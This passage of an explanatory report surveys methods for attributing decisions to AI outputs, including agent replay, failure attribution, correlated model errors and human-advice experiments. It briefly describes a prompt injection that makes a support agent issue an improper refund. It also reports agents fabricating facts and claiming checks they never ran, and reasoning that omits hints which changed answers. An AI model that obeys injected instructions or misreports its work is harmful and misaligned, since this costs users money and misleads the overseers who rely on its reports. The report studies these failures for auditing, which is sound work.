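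P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P[ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B]

Here x_A and x_B are the two estimates, and P_A and P_B are their covariance matrices, which give the variance in each direction and how errors in different directions vary together. For an estimate of a single number, P is the variance. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose it to minimize the combined uncertainty P.

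Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds their inverse covariances, P_A⁻¹ and P_B⁻¹, while covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them. In Graf's example, two estimates of the same number each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a variance of 0.5, which is right if the errors are independent but too low if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1 in both cases.

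The method therefore loses precision whenever the sources are independent. Suppose a radar locates a ship with a variance of 1 in range and 4 across the line of sight, and a camera has a variance of 4 in range and 1 across. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion gives a variance of 0.8 in each direction, while covariance intersection with ω = 1/2 gives 1.6. The total variance of 3.2 is still lower than either sensor's 5, but it is twice the total from ordinary fusion.

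Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best method. *State Estimation* also describes a "split" version for estimates known to be partly independent. This version is conservative only about the part that might be shared, so a record of where the data came from can recover some of the lost precision.

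Covariance intersection prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't show which source influenced which. Graf notes that engineers usually measure a sensor's contribution by turning it off and seeing what gets worse. That test will understate the contribution if the sensor's earlier data is still circulating in another stream.

### Direct and indirect influence

The classifier's flag could influence the officer directly, through the display, or indirectly, through the summary. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure the indirect part when several people or AI systems act in turn. In its main example, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the treatment fails, and a different recommendation would have saved the patient. That might be because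 the alternative treatment was better, or because it was no better but would have prompted the clinician to override it with something else.

To separate these explanations, they compare three scenarios:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. Everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI makes all its actual recommendations, but the clinician takes the actions from the first scenario.

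The *agent-specific effect* is the probability of a given outcome in the third scenario minus its probability in the second. It measures how much of the difference came through the clinician.

An older measure, the path-specific effect, can miss part of this influence. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's advice and take over whenever the patient becomes critical. An early recommendation from the AI may determine whether the patient becomes critical, and so whether the clinician takes over. One natural version of the path-specific effect is always zero for this clinician because it holds the patient's condition fixed. The agent-specific effect includes this influence.

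In the boarding example, the order is the outcome and the language model takes the clinician's place. If the officer sees the flag but gets the summary the language model would have written without it, the odds are 20 to 1 and the officer still boards, so the effect through the summary is zero. If the officer gets the actual summary but doesn't see the flag, the odds are 10 to 1 and the officer still boards, so the direct effect is also zero. But with both changes, the officer doesn't board, so the total effect is the whole decision.

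Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that does add up. The total effect equals the effect through the agents minus a "reverse" direct effect, found by starting from the alternative scenario and undoing only the direct change. In the boarding case, we start with neither flag nor summary, at 2.5 to 1, and restore the flag alone. The odds rise to 20 to 1 and the officer boards, so the formula assigns the whole effect to the direct route. Removing the flag first and the summary second would have assigned it all to the summary. An investigator can safely report the total, but the split depends on the order of the steps.

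The split is more informative when each route contributes to the effect. In one simulated sepsis case, a different choice by the clinician at the tenth step would have given the failed treatment an 82% chance of success. The formula attributes 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. Shapley values then divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI.

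Indirect influence was often large in the earlier simulations too. Triantafyllou and colleagues selected AI recommendations from failed treatments where an alternative would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. Even when the simulated clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, the effect through the clinician exceeded 75 points in close to 40% of these cases. Because they selected cases with large total effects, the figure doesn't describe AI advice in general.

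In a simulation, the researchers know how the clinician makes decisions, but in real cases two causal models can fit all the records equally well and still give different values for the agent-specific effect. Even experimental data would not show which value is correct. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming *noise monotonicity*. For the officer, this means that a mood that makes boarding more likely with the flag never makes it less likely without the flag. For decisions with more than two options, an investigator must also rank the options, and in the team's tests a wrong ranking sometimes produced large errors.

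### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also produce the same error without exchanging any data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

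*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, a still higher figure. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of its questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Similar training data across developers could naturally explain the shared errors, but these studies don't establish that it does. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as a possible cause of the confident errors that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared in its small sample of 46 questions.

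Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. This gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Differences in difficulty between questions explained only a small part of the shortfall.

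Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, using classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Their formula for the probability that both are wrong explains why:

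p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. A lower correlation reduces only the second term.

The formula also shows what a second classifier would be worth to the officer. Suppose that two image classifiers from different developers each flag 80% of smuggling ships and 10% of innocent ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 8. If they are independent, two flags have a combined ratio of 64. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is within the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured, though they studied language models rather than image classifiers. Both will then flag an innocent ship with probability

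0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037

and a smuggling ship with probability 0.688, by the same method. The combined ratio is 0.688 / 0.037, or about 19, so the second flag multiplies the odds by only 2.3. An officer who had nothing but the two flags and assumed independence would calculate odds of 6.4 to 1 and board. The correct odds would be about 1.9 to 1.

An auditor can find some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

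### Who saw what, and when

Copied outputs and correlated errors need different removal tests. Suppose the officer's fourth input had been a second classifier instead of the summary, again with an assumed ratio of 4. The odds in the removal table would be the same. But the second classifier would have flagged the ship with or without the first, so removing the first would correctly leave odds of 10 to 1, and the order would have been the same. An auditor can't distinguish this case from the one with the summary using only the officer's calculation, and also needs to know whether one output was an input to the other.

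A report can also depend on the classifier without repeating it. Suppose the analyst looked into the ship only because of the flag, but then relied entirely on separate sources. The report is independent evidence and deserves its ratio of 5, so there is no double counting. Yet without the flag, the officer would have had no report. The result of removing the classifier's output therefore depends on what else would have disappeared:

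| Other inputs that depended on the flag | Inputs left without it | Odds of smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Radar, analyst, fourth input | 10 to 1 |
| Summary | Radar, analyst | 2.5 to 1 |
| Summary and analyst's report | Radar | 0.5 to 1 |
| Summary, analyst's report and radar track | None | 0.1 to 1 |

To choose the right row, an auditor must know what each person or system had actually received before producing its output. Access alone doesn't establish this, since the analyst may never have opened the classifier's display. Records of what each output was derived from can help, though long chains are harder to follow. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which several language models work together, describes how one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through successive exchanges until its origin is hard to find.

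The auditor must also establish what would have replaced the output if it had been missing. Without the flag, the language model would probably still have written a summary, perhaps one reporting that the photograph showed nothing unusual. If the officer had given that summary a ratio of 1/2, the odds would have been 1.25 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. The auditor also needs to know whether the officer recognised the repetition, because an officer who did, and gave the actual summary a ratio of 1, had odds of 20 to 1 with both the flag and the summary.

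The order of events can rule out some links and suggest others. If the analyst finished the report before the drone took the photograph, the report can't be based on the flag. But the report may have been the reason for sending the drone. In that case, removing the report also removes the flag and the summary, leaving only the radar track at 0.5 to 1. The report would then pass the but-for test, which it failed when the sources were independent.

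## Experiments that rerun automated steps with one changed

An engineer can give the language model the same material without the classifier's flag to find out what the officer's summary would have contained. This is a simple form of replay. Most research on replay concerns AI *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and use tools such as search engines and databases. The researchers usually want to know which step made a task fail, but the same methods can measure the influence of any recorded input.

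### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but it only carried out a decision made one step earlier.

To find the step that mattered, Shah's software treats the recorded run as a structural causal model with four kinds of variable:

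- The *state* is everything the model had in front of it at a given step, including its instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages.
- The *action* is what the model did next. The same state can lead to different actions, because language models choose partly at random.
- The *observation* is what the tool returned.
- The *outcome* is a score from 0 to 1, calculated by a rule that the user supplies. It might be 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 if not.

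The user can then intervene on a step in five ways:

1. Resample the action, so that the same model decides again from the same state.
2. Force a particular action.
3. Replace the tool's result.
4. Edit the history that the model sees.
5. Switch to a different model from that step onwards.

After the intervention, the agent makes every later decision afresh. One rerun proves little when the choices are partly random, so the software repeats it many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. If 6 of 20 reruns end badly, the estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%.

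The method is based on resampling a step, which shows how much the outcome depended on what the model happened to choose there. But this also resamples every later step, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose the model that wrote the officer's summary first chose the order in which to read the documents, then judged whether the ship was suspicious, and finally formatted the text. Only the judgement affects the outcome. The model calls this ship suspicious 30% of the time, and it did so that night.

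| Step resampled | Steps kept as recorded | Chance that the summary calls the ship suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the order | None | 30% |
| Judging the ship | Choosing the order | 30% |
| Formatting | Choosing the order, judging the ship | 100% |

Resampling the first step has as large an effect as resampling the second, but only because it makes the model judge the ship again. Shah's *point-of-commitment rule* solves this by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the judgement, and no later decision changes the outcome.

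The rule finds the last chance to avoid the outcome, which may not be where things first went wrong. If reading a misleading document first had raised the chance of a "suspicious" verdict from 5% to 30%, the rule would still select the judgement. The answer can also depend on the number of reruns, because detecting a small effect late in the run may take many of them.

When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the software estimates Shapley values instead. It keeps various sets of steps as recorded, reruns the rest and averages what each step adds. Shah tested this on a simulated process with a known answer, where the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The true total to divide was 0.91, which implies that each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). Each step's correct share was therefore 0.455. The software gave them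 0.44 and 0.45, gave an irrelevant third step about 0, and produced a total of 0.909. Resampling one step at a time would have credited the earlier step with 0.91 and the later one with 0.70, for a total of 1.61.

This is good evidence that the estimator's arithmetic is correct. It is weak evidence about real agents, because Shah validated the method only on simulated processes. Real tools are also outside the method's scope. Rerunning a real refund could pay the customer twice, so Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools that return prepared results. An engineer rerunning the coastguard's software could likewise play back the drone's recorded photographs. But a changed step might lead the agent to request a photograph that was never taken, leaving no recorded result to return.

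### Whether a rerun matches the original

Even an unchanged rerun may not repeat the original. Companies that host models process many requests together, and the size of the batch can alter rounding enough to change the output. Shah found that a model running by itself on a local machine repeated its output exactly if it started from the same random seed. For hosted models, the software is meant to report how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Shah gives no figure for this, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

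They show how easily a mismatch can escape notice. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and when tools failed 20% of the time, it diverged in 20 states. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every divergence. But the final grade was the same in all cases, so it isn't clear how often such mismatches would change a conclusion about a real agent.

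*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for chance by pairing each changed rerun with an unchanged one. It uses 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online shop. A second model reads each run, picks a step and proposes a different action. The software restores the state before that step and lets the agent continue five times from the new action and five times from its original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points, though its lead over the others was too small to be reliable. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

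The unchanged reruns rarely succeeded here, because Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the agents tended to repeat. In other settings an agent might often succeed on a second try without any change, and someone who compared the changed rerun only with the original run would wrongly attribute that success to the change. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the agent first went wrong at the repaired step, since a later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake.

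Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, object that conclusions from replay can be unstable when several agents work together, because changing one step alters the prompts, tool results and coordination that follow. This makes it hard to identify a single cause. It is less of a problem for measuring influence, since the later changes are part of the step's influence, but it does mean that a handful of reruns may not be enough.

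### Asking a model to read the log

Reruns are costly and sometimes impossible, so many researchers instead ask a language model to read the log and name the step at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the standard test of this, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that often required searching the web. Three experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the *decisive error*. An error by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

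Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ is the recorded run, τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same run with the error corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. This is a but-for test applied to a single step. If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest. The experts applied the definition by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have achieved, without rerunning anything.

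The best early accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Shah cites the 14.2% figure as a reason to prefer replay, but more recent models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, using short transcripts (9 steps on average) and long ones (29 on average). The table gives three of their results.

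| Model | Right step, short | Right step, long | Right agent, short | Right agent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |

The exact percentages imply only 63 short transcripts and 28 long ones. Opus 5 trails GPT-5.6 Terra by one transcript on the short ones and trails Opus 4.8 by one on the long ones. Opus 5's 36% on long transcripts is 10 out of 28, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 54%.

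Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on seven small open models. For Qwen 7B, the best prompt found the right step in 14% of short transcripts and 7% of long ones, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. The team interprets this to mean that the models encode the answer but fail to express it. Some of the gap may instead exist because the probes learned from labelled transcripts and the prompted models did not. A probe could pick up the labellers' habits, such as a tendency to choose certain kinds of step. The team didn't probe any of the large commercial models.

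Reading the log in a more structured way also helps. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) have a model map how information passed between steps, trace the failure backwards and choose the faulty step from at most four candidates. Using GPT-4o, a much older model than Opus 5, their method found the right step in 50.00% of the 126 short logs and 32.76% of the 58 long ones. They describe both results as the best so far, but for short logs that depends on which figure is used for the previous best method. Liao and colleagues put it at 45.60%, while its developers, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), reported 52.00% in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*.

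Liao and colleagues call the last stage of their method "counterfactual verification", but in that stage a model only judges whether a correction would have worked. When a report describes its method as counterfactual, an investigator should check whether the results come from a rerun or from a model's prediction of one, because the prediction is weaker evidence.

Reading a run's records can also be combined with rerunning the system. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records and a working copy of the software. A model given only the agents' outputs identified the right step 17% of the time. Adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised this to 30%, and letting the model test its answers by rerunning the system raised it to 33%. In this experiment, the added information helped far more than the reruns.

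### The earliest decisive error

These accuracy figures measure agreement with a label, and the label depends on a convention. People can agree on what happened and what would have prevented it, yet label different steps as the cause. Suppose the summarising model misreads a document at step 2, and a second model that checks the text approves it at step 4. Correcting either step would have prevented the error. Who&When's rule selects step 2 because it came first. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable and would select step 4, because the checker was responsible for catching such mistakes. Shah's rule would also select step 4 if the checker sometimes rejects the same text when run again.

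People who apply no such rule often choose different steps. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

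Who&When's labels may also point to a step after the fault began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model re-read 88 of Who&When's runs and record where the fault first entered. In 37 of them, the model placed it before the labelled step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. This doesn't always contradict the label, because the decisive fault can come later than the first. The team also didn't have people check the model's annotations.

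They also found a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the labelled mistake belongs to a different agent, most often the one that browsed the web. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes one such run, in which the labelled mistake was an early, incomplete web search that the agents could still have recovered from.

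Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing failures deliberately. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a successor benchmark called Who&When Pro replays a successful run up to some step and then inserts an error. The researchers know which step they changed, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### Many failures and one failure

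Methods that are unreliable on a single run can still give useful totals. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each agent was at fault across the long runs. All three of their early methods and the human labellers blamed the same agent most often, though no method named the right step in more than about 9% of those runs. If a method's mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the other agents, the agent most often at fault will still get the most blame.

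However, errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The web-browsing agent ranked first in Zhang and colleagues' count and was also the agent most often labeled as responsible for runs that ended in a crash. A model could match the labels for this agent by making the same error.

Totals can also reflect the choice of cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of tests in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The instructions arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the test tasks. After adjustment for other differences, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that service responses were any more dangerous than local files. Similarly, if a coastguard's classifier runs on 85% of patrols, it will probably have been running during about 85% of wrongful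 boardings, even if no officer ever looks at it.

Totals are useful to a service deciding which component to improve, if it allows for such effects, but much less useful to someone investigating a single boarding. A method that is right about half the time can justify rerunning a step to test it, but can't establish that the step was the cause.

### Removing documents from a summary

When a model writes a summary, an investigator will usually want to know which of the source documents influenced it. Engineers can test this by *ablation*, which means removing a document, generating the summary again and comparing the results. They also need to repeat the run with all the documents present, because the wording can vary even when the documents stay the same. They should decide in advance what counts as a difference, such as whether the summary calls the ship suspicious.

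Suppose an engineer generates 20 summaries from everything the model received that night and another 20 from the same inputs without the classifier's flag. All of the first 20 describe the ship as suspicious, compared with 3 of the second 20. The flag therefore raised the rate from 15% to 100%.

If another document in the folder had quoted the flag, the engineer would have had to remove both to see this effect. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since even ten documents can be removed in 1,023 combinations. It helps to know which documents share an origin and remove those together.

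Deleting a document also shortens the material, which could affect the summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that researchers have also altered an agent's history by substituting harmless text of the same length, or by keeping the words and changing their stated source. In one experiment they cite, a model openly corrected wrong claims from its own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the identical words were presented as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The flag might likewise have more or less influence depending on whether the folder labels it as a classifier's output or an analyst's finding. Deleting the flag would not separate the effect of its label from that of its content.

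### Models' accounts of their own inputs

Asking a model what it relied on, or reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, is much easier than rerunning a step, but that reasoning can omit an input that changed the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In the cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

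A model's account can also include sources it never used. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs, and in 25 of them the first fault was a fabrication. An agent asserted a fact it had not observed, reported a lookup or check it had never performed, or gave a tool a made-up placeholder that the tool accepted. In 41 runs, an agent had received evidence against the error and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged such evidence but carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

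A summary that cites the radar track but not the classifier's flag is therefore weak evidence that the radar track influenced it and the flag did not. If the model and its inputs are still available, an engineer can test either claim by ablation, which means removing that input and rerunning the model. The summary's citations can still help the engineer choose which document to remove first.

### The human step and missing records

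Replay can show what the summary would have contained without the flag, which is one of the facts missing from the boarding calculation. In the example above, 17 of 20 summaries written without the flag did not call the ship suspicious. With such a summary, the odds would have been no higher than the 2.5 to 1 from the radar and the analyst, and the officer would not have boarded. The other 3 summaries did call it suspicious. If the officer had given those a ratio of 4, as on the night, the odds would have been 10 to 1 and the officer would have boarded. So the probability that the classifier's flag made the difference is about 85%, and with only 20 reruns the 95% interval runs from 64% to 95%.

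That figure assumes the officer's rule, which rerunning the software can't test. Who&When and the other failure logs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* include no human participants. Conversations between people and models do, but researchers can't rerun the person. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies, then replays the user's later messages unchanged. This isolates how the model responds to its own history but can't show how the user would have reacted to the different reply. If an engineer replayed the boarding this way, with the officer's order fixed as recorded, the classifier would appear to have had no influence on the order, whatever the screen displayed.

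Missing records can also prevent replay of the automated steps. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from its logs, because the logs contain what the agents produced but not what they received. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a rerun can't be expected to reproduce model outputs, clock readings, random choices or replies from outside services, so the system has to save them when they first occur. If the coastguard kept the summary but not the folder of source documents, an engineer would have to reconstruct the folder, and the result of removing the flag would depend partly on what the engineer put in it.

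## Experiments on how far people follow AI advice

An investigator can't repeat the officer's night with the classifier switched off, but researchers can give many people the same problem, vary the advice and record what changes. Many of these experiments use the *judge-advisor* design. A person (the judge) makes a first judgment alone, then sees a recommendation from an advisor, then makes a final judgment. If the judgments are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

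weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. A negative weight means they moved away from it.

Suppose an officer who has seen only the radar track and the analyst's report puts the probability of smuggling at 71%, the 2.5 to 1 odds from the boarding example. A computer then displays an estimate of 95%, and the officer settles on 77%. The officer has moved 6 of a possible 24 points, so the weight of advice is 0.25. That weight is fairly small, but the advice changed the decision because it moved the officer past the 75% needed to board. A second officer starts at 20%, sees the same 95% and ends at 65%. This officer's weight of advice is 45/75, or 0.6, but the officer would not board with or without the advice. Weight of advice measures how far a judgment moved,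 and whether that changed the decision also depends on the starting point and the threshold.

The measure doesn't work when the advice matches the first judgment, because the denominator is then zero. It is also unstable when the two are close, since a change of one or two points can produce a very large ratio.

### Two AIs and a human expert

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) used this design in an online game that 69 participants played as a university course assignment. Acting as city managers, they forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The game presented advice as coming from an "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had fixed every recommendation in advance, so the results show how people respond to numbers with different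 labels, not how persuasive any real AI is.

In the first eight rounds, the advice appeared automatically after the first forecast. Each participant had two rounds with each source alone and two with both AIs. Liu and Sinchaisri summarised the single-source rounds in two ways:

| Source shown alone | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
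| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI comes first by one measure and last by the other, although both use the same forecasts. The average weight of advice counts every participant equally. The fitted weight is the single number *w* that best predicts everyone's final forecasts from the equation

final forecast = (1 − *w*) × first forecast + *w* × advice

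"Best" here means the smallest total of squared errors, and this gives more importance to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. In effect, each round counts in proportion to the square of that distance. Suppose one participant moves 1 unit towards advice that is 10 units away, and another moves 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4. But the fitted weight is

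(0.1 × 10² + 0.7 × 100²) / (10² + 100²) = 0.69

All three fitted weights in the table are higher than the averages, so participants must have moved a larger fraction of the way toward the advice when it was further from their first forecasts. This is perhaps because people who had little idea of the answer made poor first forecasts and then relied heavily on the advice. The gap between the fitted weight and the average is largest for the enterprise AI, which is why its rank changes.

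Neither ranking is reliable. The intervals for the fitted weights overlap, and the differences between the averages are small enough to be due to chance. Each source also came with different forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone, so a source may have looked influential because its tasks were hard. The average better describes a typical round, while the fitted weight mostly describes rounds in which the advice could have changed the forecast a lot.

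With both AIs on screen, the fitted weights were 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. If a participant first forecasts 400, the enterprise AI recommends 500 and the personal AI recommends 600, the predicted final forecast is

0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 500 + 0.28 × 600 = 493

The personal AI's influence depends on what the participant would have forecast without it, so measuring it requires an assumption beyond the AI's weight of 0.28. The participant might have kept the other two inputs in the same proportion, as Liu and Sinchaisri assume in their mathematical model. The enterprise AI's weight would then rise to 0.37/0.72, or 0.51, and the forecast would be 451. Or the participant might have given the enterprise AI a weight of 0.65, as people who saw it alone did, and forecast 465. The personal AI therefore changed the forecast by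 42 under the first assumption or 28 under the second. The data are consistent with both, because the interval around 0.65 includes 0.51.

The experiment also had no group that made a second forecast without advice. Average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 over the first eight rounds, but some participants may have improved simply by thinking again.

### Advice that people never opened

In ten later rounds, the enterprise AI's advice stayed on screen, but participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. With a four-character code, they tried in 54% of rounds and succeeded in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code and eight seconds to type it, they tried in 42% of rounds and succeeded in 20% of rounds. Over all ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the personal AI's advice, and three saw it every time. The codes became harder as the game went on,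 so boredom may account for some of the decline.

An average hides this division. If a recommendation has a weight of 0.28 when people see it, and they see it 20% of the time, its average weight is about 0.06. But its weight would be 0.06 in hardly any single forecast, since its direct weight is exactly zero in most rounds. For one boarding, knowing whether the officer opened the classifier's display would be more useful than a more precise average.

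AI advice that the user never consults can still have an effect if another advisor reacts to it. Most of Liu and Sinchaisri's paper is a mathematical study of an advisor who knows what a user's personal AI will recommend, but not whether the user will consult it. The advisor's best strategy is to shift its own recommendation in the opposite direction from the AI's. The more likely the user is to consult the AI, the larger the shift should be.

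They tried a simple version of this in the final rounds. If the correct answer was 500 and the personal AI recommended 600, the enterprise AI recommended 400, so that the errors would cancel if participants weighted both recommendations equally. Average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants in those rounds always saw both recommendations. But suppose someone with a first forecast of 450 sees only the adjusted recommendation of 400. If they give it a weight of 0.65, their final forecast is 417.5. With the unadjusted recommendation of 500, it would have been 482.5. The personal AI has lowered the forecast by 65, although the person never read its advice. An investigator who checked only what the person had opened would miss this.

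### Several AIs at once

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site and asked each to make 50 yes-or-no predictions. Depending on the group, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. After giving a first answer, they saw predictions from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for its predictions. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

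In two of the tasks, three AIs helped more than one did. In the income task, for example, final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five AIs were not reliably better than one in any task.

Weight of advice doesn't suit yes-or-no answers, so Tsuchiya and Baba used the *switch fraction*, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the AI's answer, or to the majority's if there were several AIs. It measures influence better than simple agreement, which includes cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. With one AI in the income task, 86% of final answers matched the AI's, but participants switched in only 54% of the cases where they had initially disagreed.

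The number of AIs had no reliable effect on switching. The level of agreement among them was strongly related to it, as these switch fractions for groups with five AIs show:

| Task | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single AI could therefore matter even when it couldn't change the majority. When four AIs already agreed about a defendant, participants switched 67% of the time if the fifth AI joined the others and 38% if it dissented. That difference may overstate the fifth AI's effect, because the researchers didn't assign agreement at random. The AIs probably agreed more often on clear-cut cases, where a participant who looked again might have switched anyway. A better test would show different people the same case with only one AI's answer reversed.

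Unanimous panels also led people into mistakes. In the income task with three AIs, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when only two were. The AIs' agreement was weak evidence because they were all decision trees from one collection trained on the same 500 cases. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people treated the agreement as a consensus of experts, although some participants said they were only counting votes. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on accuracy or switching.

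### Felt influence and actual change

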